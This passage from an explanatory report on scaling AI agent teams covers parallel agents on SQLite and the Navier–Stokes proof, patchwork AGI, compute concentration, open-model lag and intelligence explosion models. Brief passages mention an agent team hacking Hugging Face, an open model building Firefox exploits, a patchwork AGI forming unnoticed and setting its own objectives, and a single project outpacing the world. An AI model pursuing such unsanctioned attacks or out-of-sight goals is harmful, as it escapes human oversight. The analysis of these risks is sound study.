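The experiment never used Composer 2.5 as a planner, so it doesn't show how much the strong planner contributed. The agents couldn't look at SQLite's code during the test, but the code is public and their models had probably seen it in training. Workers might need much more help with a program that nobody has written before. Cursor also has a commercial interest in showing that its own cheap model is good enough.

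### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 agents to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute posed it for its $1 million prize.

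OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on September 1 on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents used a new, unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

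Early on, a group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Its staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. So people still did some of the coordinating, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

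The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the proof passed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on a related problem, and OpenAI denied the allegations.

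The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, each wrote on average about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second, and sent about 270 messages, or three per hour. With so few messages, the agents must have spent most of their time working alone.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent that never stops. Ord's λ gives a rough idea of how long a single agent would have needed:

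if λ = 0.5: 10,000^0.5 × 88 hours = 100 × 88 hours ≈ 1 year

if λ = 0.7: 10,000^0.7 × 88 hours ≈ 630 × 88 hours ≈ 6 years

These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since Ord's worked example had only four agents. They also hold only if one agent could keep making progress on a single problem for years, which nobody has shown. If a single agent would get stuck or lose track of its work after a few weeks, the team did something one agent couldn't have done in any amount of time.

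OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. If the values of λ above are right, a single agent would have used about $65,000 of tokens over one year, or $410,000 over six. By this estimate, OpenAI paid millions of dollars extra to have the proof within a week.

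We can't tell from this run how much of the effect came from the number of agents and how much came from a stronger model. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. The Euler result suggests that the model's strength mattered a great deal, because about 100 agents solved a problem that had also been open for a long time. But OpenAI had chosen that problem as an easier one. A better test would run 10,000 GPT-6 Astra agents with the same hints, or only 100 agents of the stronger model with more time.

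### Do teams add intelligence or only speed?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents does much more to make AI faster than to make it smarter. Teams can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the team grows, and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In Naam's comparison, the gains in experiments are far below those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion.

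Naam's conclusion is compatible with Ord's estimate of λ. Ord converts extra agents into extra tokens for a single agent, but those tokens may improve its results only slightly. Suppose an agent's score on a hard benchmark rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. With a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, ten times as many agents would add only 2.5 to 3.5 points in the same amount of time. A million agents would add 15 to 21 points, if the pattern held that far. Such a team might be hundreds or thousands of times faster than one agent at work the agent can already do, and still fail at most of the problems the agent can't solve.

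Naam acknowledges that the experimental data is limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog *Noahpinion*, doubted that the argument matters much while the models themselves keep improving so steadily. His point is fair for AI progress in general, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to spend its computing power on more copies or on a better model.

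Clark had argued two weeks earlier, in response to Ord, that returns to larger teams could increase as people learn to coordinate agents. Clark thinks teams of agents can already achieve more than the sum of their parts, and cites a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. One incident doesn't establish how returns change with team size. The SQLite runs are better evidence for Clark's argument, because the models and the task stayed the same and only the coordination changed. After four hours, the old teams had passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, compared with 73% to 85% for the new ones. So λ depends partly on the coordination software, and measurements from a badly organised team will underestimate what agents can do.

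Models may also learn to organise themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many teams of agents depended on elaborate prompts written by people, and predicted that this wouldn't last. Developers could train agents in groups and reward them for the group's results, so that they learn when to divide a task and what to tell each other. Lin suggests a small version of this, rewarding agents during training for writing notes that help their successors. Economists can treat the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology that improves over time, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* does.

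Both sides could be right about different tasks. Much of the waste in Cursor's old team came from collisions and duplicated work, and better organisation removed most of it. But organisation can't remove the delay when each step depends on the result of the one before. A planner can sometimes avoid that delay by testing, say, 20 changes to a program at once, but this doesn't work if the first result determines which change is worth testing next. Naam suspects that the structure of machine learning problems may limit how well agents can divide them, in which case better teamwork would speed up AI research less than ordinary programming.

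## Will capability sit in copies of one model or in a network of different ones?

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem all ran on essentially one model, while some of Cursor's database teams combined a strong model with a cheap one. Forecasters disagree about which arrangement will become normal for advanced AI. Companies may train a few general models and run copies of them everywhere. Or thousands of specialised systems may trade services, forming a network that can do far more than any of its members.

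The answer affects how to measure AI capability. If a few general models do all the work, testing them reveals most of that capability, but if it comes from the network, testing every model individually could still miss it.

### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest early statement of the network view. It describes AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design, whereas most writing on superintelligence at the time described a single agent with goals of its own. One of these services is developing new ones. A system that can supply any service, including ones it has to build first, is as general as an agent that can learn any task.

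Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. Agents still exist in this picture, but as products the system makes for particular jobs.

Drexler's case for specialists starts from human organisations. A chemist and a financial manager need little of each other's knowledge, so they can train at the same time, and neither would gain much from doing the other's daily work. Their coordinator needs to know only a little of what each knows. Drexler expected the same to hold for machines.

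The system then has to match each task to the right service. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks are close together and each service covers a region. Software turns a request into a list of numbers that marks a point in this space, then looks for the nearest services. Online shops already use this method to match customers' searches to products. If no service covers the point, the request goes to a service that builds new ones, which covers a very large region but takes longer to start and needs a fuller description of the task.

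Later developments have weakened part of this argument. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were the best at playing the board game Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. Since then, a single design, the transformer, has spread to language, images, biology and robotics, and one language model can translate, write programs and interpret photographs.

Drexler also pointed to a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language, although nobody had assigned these specialties. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps. But the experts were all parts of one model, so anyone who copied the model copied all of them. Many current models work in a similar way. The benefits of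 dividing labour therefore don't by themselves imply a network of separate systems.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the network view in December 2025. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. A patchwork AGI would be a group of agents that each fall short of this but have complementary skills and resources, such as access to particular tools. The group could act like a company, with shared plans, or like a financial market, where prices combine what many traders know with no one in charge.

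Their economic argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support many specialists, and much AI progress would come from better ways of sending each task to the right one. Developers also create specialists when they build software around a model for one field, since the software that makes an agent good at tax returns may make it worse at other work.

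Such a network becomes general only if its agents can find one another and exchange work, which requires common standards. Two early standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

A dense network can form only if agents are also easy to deploy. If a company needs months to fit each new agent into its systems, the network will stay sparse. Electricity and computers both took a long time to raise productivity because firms first had to reorganise around them. But if common standards removed most of the work of fitting agents in, the network could grow dense very quickly.

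Finally, the network needs a way to assign tasks. A coordinating agent could do this, or the agents could buy skills from one another. A better coordinator could suddenly make an existing network generally capable, even if none of the other agents had improved. The network might also include people. If it hired human experts for narrow or physical tasks but set its own objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

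This could happen without anyone noticing. The paper suggests watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. It also suggests looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The first sign would be hard to confirm, because a tester would have to give every member many attempts at a problem before concluding that only the group could solve it.

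One of the paper's premises has also weakened. It says that single models have very uneven skills, and that most could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person more than three hours. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now have a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Better models would also make a better network, but the faster single models improve, the less time a network has to become general before one of them does.

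### The case for copies of one model

General models have taken over a lot of work that might have gone to specialised ones. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But they use language models for tasks such as reading papers, writing and programming, so this doesn't show that a general model can replace AlphaFold. Instead, a few specialised tools seem to remain in use alongside a general model that does everything else.

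Training costs also favour general models, because a developer pays them once and can spread them over every copy. A specialist has to save enough money in use to cover the cost of making it:

tokens needed to break even = cost of making the specialist ÷ saving per token

Suppose a specialist model saves a company $1 per million tokens. If training the model from scratch costs $100 million, it breaks even after 100 trillion tokens. If the company can make it for $100,000 by fine-tuning a general model, it breaks even after 100 billion. A company that uses a billion tokens a day would break even in 100 days with the fine-tuned model, but in about 270 years with one trained from scratch.

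These figures are invented, but they suggest that most specialists will be modified versions of a few general models. Even a fine-tuned specialist has to recover its cost quickly, because general models of the same ability keep getting cheaper.

Copies can also pool what they learn. In Drexler's example, a developer of self-driving cars can use its whole fleet's experience, millions of miles a day, to improve the software in every car.

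Copies of one model can also share work with less computation. After one copy processes a text, another can reuse the stored results, whereas a different model normally has to process the text from the beginning. An agent can instead send a different model a short summary, but the summary may leave out something that model needs.

The strongest reason to expect a network is that agents differ in what they are allowed to see and do. A hospital's agent can read patient records, and an insurer's agent can approve payments. Neither organization will give the other's agent full access, however capable the model is, so the two agents would have to exchange services even if they ran on identical weights. Such a network fits the definition of patchwork AGI, which includes differences in access as well as skill, but it doesn't require many different models.

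The most likely outcome seems to be a mix of both, with a large and varied network of agents, most of which run on a few model families.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued on Hanson's blog about whether advanced AI would arise in one place or spread across the economy. According to the summary page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they met to debate it again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011.

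Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could advance so fast that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. In his view, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology building on earlier ones, as the railway built on the steam engine.

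In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed a thought experiment to show what a local takeoff would require. An imaginary firm called UberTool has tools so good at improving one another that it plans to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson thought an investor should be very sceptical of such a plan, since real firms buy most of their tools from others and lose their lead when others copy them.

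In his Overcoming Bias post "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that new technologies appear in many forms and then converge. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes once had serious backers, but standards formed around other designs, and people who kept to unusual ones tended to lose out. He argued that AI systems that could share what they had learned would likewise have an advantage over isolated ones. A reader objected that it might be unsafe for one system to take in raw material from another, because the material would be hard to check.

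In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson gave the further reason that the human brain seems to consist of many modules with different structures, which made him doubt that a few insights could produce ability in many areas at once. According to the notes, a fast takeoff would be more likely if a small set of learning algorithms could let an AI learn many skills quickly. The result could be very complicated even if the algorithms were simple.

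Language models look a lot like this second possibility. Developers didn't have to design separate modules for law and chemistry, because one training method produced both skills. On this point, the evidence so far goes against Hanson. But no project has left the others behind, and several companies have models of similar strength, which is closer to what he expected. Developers' convergence on the transformer also fits his account, although it suggests a world with few designs rather than many. The central disagreement was about what happens when AI can improve itself without much human help, and the spread of today's models can't settle that.

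### How many strong models will there be?

Forecasters count models by training compute, the total number of operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The first model known to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Two forecasts from that spring, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), extrapolate from the same database of notable models.

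| Forecast | Training compute above | By | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI's ranges run from a scenario where investment levels off to one where it booms.

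These numbers grow mainly because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs get larger, so they don't necessarily point to a world of many strong models. In Epoch AI's central forecast, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model that only just passes 10^26 in 2030 would have less than a thousandth of the largest model's training compute.

The number of models near the frontier hardly changes. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run so far. Epoch AI uses a similar definition and expects 11 in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. In 2023, models in this top group accounted for about 90% of the training compute used for models in the database.

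The forecasts can't show whether a network of specialists is forming, because they count only new training runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model, since the company made R1 by training V3 further. A thousand specialists fine-tuned from V3 would add nothing to the total. Epoch AI's database also misses many smaller models. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable enough to include.

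### Who holds the computing power?

No single developer has most of the world's AI chips. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in H100-equivalents. The estimates include all the chips each company used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
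| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but data centres take time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore used about 20 to 30% of those running, and all five developers together probably used less than half.

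Much of the rest has little to do with language models. Meta, for example, uses a large share of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see. Other chips run models for biology, robotics or image generation. So many kinds of specialised AI systems already exist, but the network view would require them to trade services with one another, and most don't.

The leading companies' share of computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and both trends continue. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This is a simple extrapolation, and the two companies would run into the limits of chip production before long.

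AI developers don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity that included an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, cannot use much of the computing power its parent company owns.

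Ownership by country is more lopsided, with an estimated 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the estimate comes from customs records and includes chips China makes itself. But models cross borders much more easily than chips. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American company can download one and run it on chips in Texas.

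### How quickly do open models catch up?

Open-weight models spread capability to anyone with suitable hardware, so the time they take to catch up roughly measures how long a developer can keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch AI's method favors open models. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model to count as caught up, the lag rises to six months. The lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K2.6 was about eight months behind when measured from GPT-5's release, but Epoch AI starts counting only when a clearly better closed model appears.

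Other tests show similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The British government's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

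The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their best models, which hides part of the gap. A lag of six to ten months therefore seems more realistic than four. Even so, open models can already do some difficult work. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

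Customers have reasons to use both closed and open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that people keep paying for the best closed models because these can do new and more valuable tasks. Once an open model can do a task, it does so far more cheaply. If this continues, the newest abilities will stay with a few companies while older ones spread widely. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

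### Few models can have many owners

The number of different models doesn't show how concentrated power is. A single company could own a network of thousands of specialist models, and a million people could each run their own copy of the same open-weight model.

Ownership may affect how varied the models become. OpenAI serves around a billion people and can replace the model behind its service for all of them at once, so its copies stay nearly uniform. Nobody can replace every copy of an open-weight model. Some users will keep the original, some will install the next version, and others will fine-tune their copies. Identical copies could gradually become a network of different models without anyone planning it.

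## How much would millions of automated researchers speed up research?

AI companies want to use large numbers of copies to improve AI. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies, or copies of a better model, and those copies can then look for still better algorithms. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

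The automated workforce could be very large from the start. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that a model as good as an expert costs about as much to run as today's models. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. But progress won't necessarily speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

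### When does the loop accelerate?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains the loop with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further doubling takes more papers. The table compares what happens if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling and what happens if it rises by half.

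| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, if they triple | Time | Papers, if they rise by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. If it triples, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fizzles out. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Forethought sees no good reason to expect those limits just above human ability.

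Economists use a more general version of this model:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, S is the research effort, and c is a constant. λ is the parallel exponent, so twice as many researchers make progress 2^λ times as fast. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same number of researchers make progress 2^β times more slowly. Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, S rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The formula then becomes:

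growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Forecasters often use the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which must be above 1 for an explosion. In Forethought's example, λ is 1, and r is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples and 1.7 if it rises by half.

This model treats a more capable researcher as if it were several ordinary ones, which may be wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. In its model, a fixed number of automated researchers can't sustain exponential growth just by becoming more capable. Software also has to become more efficient, so that the number of researchers keeps growing.

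Better research taste, meaning better judgement about which experiments to run, may matter more than this suggests. In a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, improvements in taste can make progress accelerate by themselves. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated how quickly taste improves as models become more capable. Using that estimate in the forecasting model raised the share of simulations with such an acceleration from 51% to 88%. The paper describes its results as naive extrapolations, but they suggest that estimates based only on the number of researchers could miss much of the speedup.

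### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software in a field improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought collected several estimates by Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

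Forethought raised these figures to between 1 and 4 because they leave out gains from fine-tuning and entirely new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress happened while researchers were getting more hardware, and an explosion on a fixed supply of chips would not have that help. It concluded that an explosion is "decently likely" if AI can do all the research and nobody steps in to slow it down, but that we can't be confident either way.

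Even if the loop slows down over time, it could bring a lot of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. At those averages, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent software progress suggests, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months. But two of the three 90% intervals for r extend well below 1.

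A λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's estimate for teams of agents was 0.5 to 0.7. But the two figures are hard to compare, because historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β much more tightly than either value alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an economy-wide example. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75, so the ratio, r, is about 0.3 in both cases.

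Agents could still have a lower λ than the human researchers who produced the historical data. Suppose r was 1.4 for human researchers and their true λ was 0.7, which would make β 0.5. Agents that worked together as well as the humans did would keep r at 1.4. Agents with a λ of 0.5 would lower r to 1, and progress would continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

Chan and colleagues point out several other problems with the estimates. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates may credit research with some gains that came from better hardware, which would make r look too high. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Leaving out improvements made after the main training run would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting how many people had published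 papers, which could bias r in either direction. Economists have mostly tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at 100% or 1,000%.

Growth in hardware would help as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that if hardware and software together continue to improve about 10-fold a year, the same money will pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Little more than a year of AI progress could therefore offset more than 40 years of rising research difficulty, provided that so many researchers can work usefully at once.

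### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 conversations, and data came up in 5.

Better software will ease this limit only if useful experiments can stay small. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a given model lets the same chips train twice as many models of that size. But researchers may learn little about the next frontier model from an experiment that uses less than, for example, a hundredth of that model's training compute. A company would then use the better algorithm to make both its frontier model and its experiments more powerful, and the number of experiments would stay the same. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion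 is impossible if experiments must grow with the frontier model, but nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth.

Forethought suggests several ways around the problem. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Automated researchers could also check each experiment for bugs before it starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little training, such as better tools and instructions for agents. These ideas seem reasonable but may be less useful for finding algorithms that only work well at large scale.

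*Athanor* (2026) describes a project in which a team of agents spent four days looking for better ways to train a model that had already been through its main training run. The project cost about $11,800, of which 9% went to the agents' own thinking and nearly all the rest to GPU time. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish, so doing everything else instantly would have saved at most 13% of the time. More agents could have tested other ideas in parallel, but only with more GPUs.

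Sometimes chips are idle while agents wait to use them. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with more than a thousand agent sessions trying to write faster programs for GPUs. About five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time, because agents reserved them while still preparing their programs. After engineers made agents prepare their programs before reserving a GPU, along with several other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same GPUs. The project didn't vary the number of agents, but adding more before these changes would probably have just made the queue longer.

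Training time also limits how fast research can go, because a frontier model can take three months or more to train and can't help design its successor until it exists. Companies could shorten training by accepting a smaller gain in capability. In Forethought's example, a company that made training 30 times more efficient could use a factor of 3 to cut the training run to a third of its length and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, though it regards the question as open.

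### Trammell's ceiling

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks the standard model is implausible in implying that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. For example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

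Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. At any time, the available parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results, lets only so many researchers work usefully at once. Any effort beyond that adds nothing:

effective research effort = the smaller of the available effort and the ceiling

For example, suppose λ is 0.5 and a company goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researchers. Without a ceiling, research would speed up by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32. With a ceiling of 50,000, it would speed up by a factor of only 50^0.5, or about 7, and the other 950,000 researchers would contribute nothing. If better coordination raised the ceiling to 200,000, that speed would double without any new chips.

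What happens in the long run depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research effort, it makes no difference, and the standard model's result holds.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology itself advances, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress won't keep accelerating.

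In a simplified version of the model, the ceiling rises in proportion to A^φ. When the ceiling limits research, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ − β), so growth accelerates only if φ is greater than β ÷ λ, which is 1 ÷ r. With an r of 1.4, φ has to be above about 0.7, which means the ceiling must rise by more than about 64% each time the algorithms become twice as good. An r above 1 is therefore not enough for an explosion if teamwork improves too slowly.

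There are good reasons to expect a low limit on the speedup. Some steps have to happen in order. A training run, for example, is a long series of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. A million researchers also need a million different plans. Trammell suggests that because copies share biases, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

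However, automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because a new copy can start with everything in another copy's context. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but perhaps only once. Developers could later train copies to think differently from one another, and eventually make a team of copies more varied than a human team of the same size.

The ceiling may be less sharp than Trammell's formula implies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would do the most easily divided work first, leaving work that is increasingly hard to divide. λ would then fall gradually as the population grew. The result would be much the same for a company deciding how many copies to run, but returns would drop less suddenly, so the company would have less warning.

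### Has anyone measured it?

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. A good problem would be training NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The experiment would show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size can increase with better coordination. It would also have to distinguish the effect of duplicated work from the problem getting harder as the solution improves.

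The closest published test so far is by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs, writing formal proofs and designing a structure. The agents ran on a small model with 27 billion weights, and teammates used a forum to share what they learned. On four of the tasks, the researchers also tried single teams of up to 100 agents. All four scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. On two of the four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

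The researchers then divided 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. So the number of agents that can work usefully on these tasks depends on how they are organized, as Trammell's argument implies. But picking the best result requires a reliable way to judge results, which much research lacks.

Wang and colleagues also let a single agent work longer. On one machine learning task, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100 between 6 and 12 hours. Poor returns to extra effort therefore don't necessarily come from bad teamwork.

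Larger groups of agents have done better at rebuilding software. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents reached 51%, and 1,024 agents reached 55%. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. The scores showed no sign of a hard ceiling, but copying an existing program is easier to plan than research because everyone knows what the result should do. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports diminishing returns for teams of up to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks.

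Little of this evidence concerns AI research itself. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four agents working in parallel. The four agents did better on three of the four tasks but no better on the fourth, which involved training a small language model. That task is the most similar to the one Trammell proposed, but four agents are far too few to find a ceiling on the gains from parallel work.

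Researchers don't yet agree on how to organise teams of AI agents. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared findings and had specialised roles wrote GPU programs that ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those written by agents that only shared findings. Wang and colleagues, however, found that their teams did worse when a manager assigned the work. The best way to coordinate agents seems to depend on the task and the model, which makes it hard to extrapolate from a hundred agents to a million.

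### What AI companies have measured

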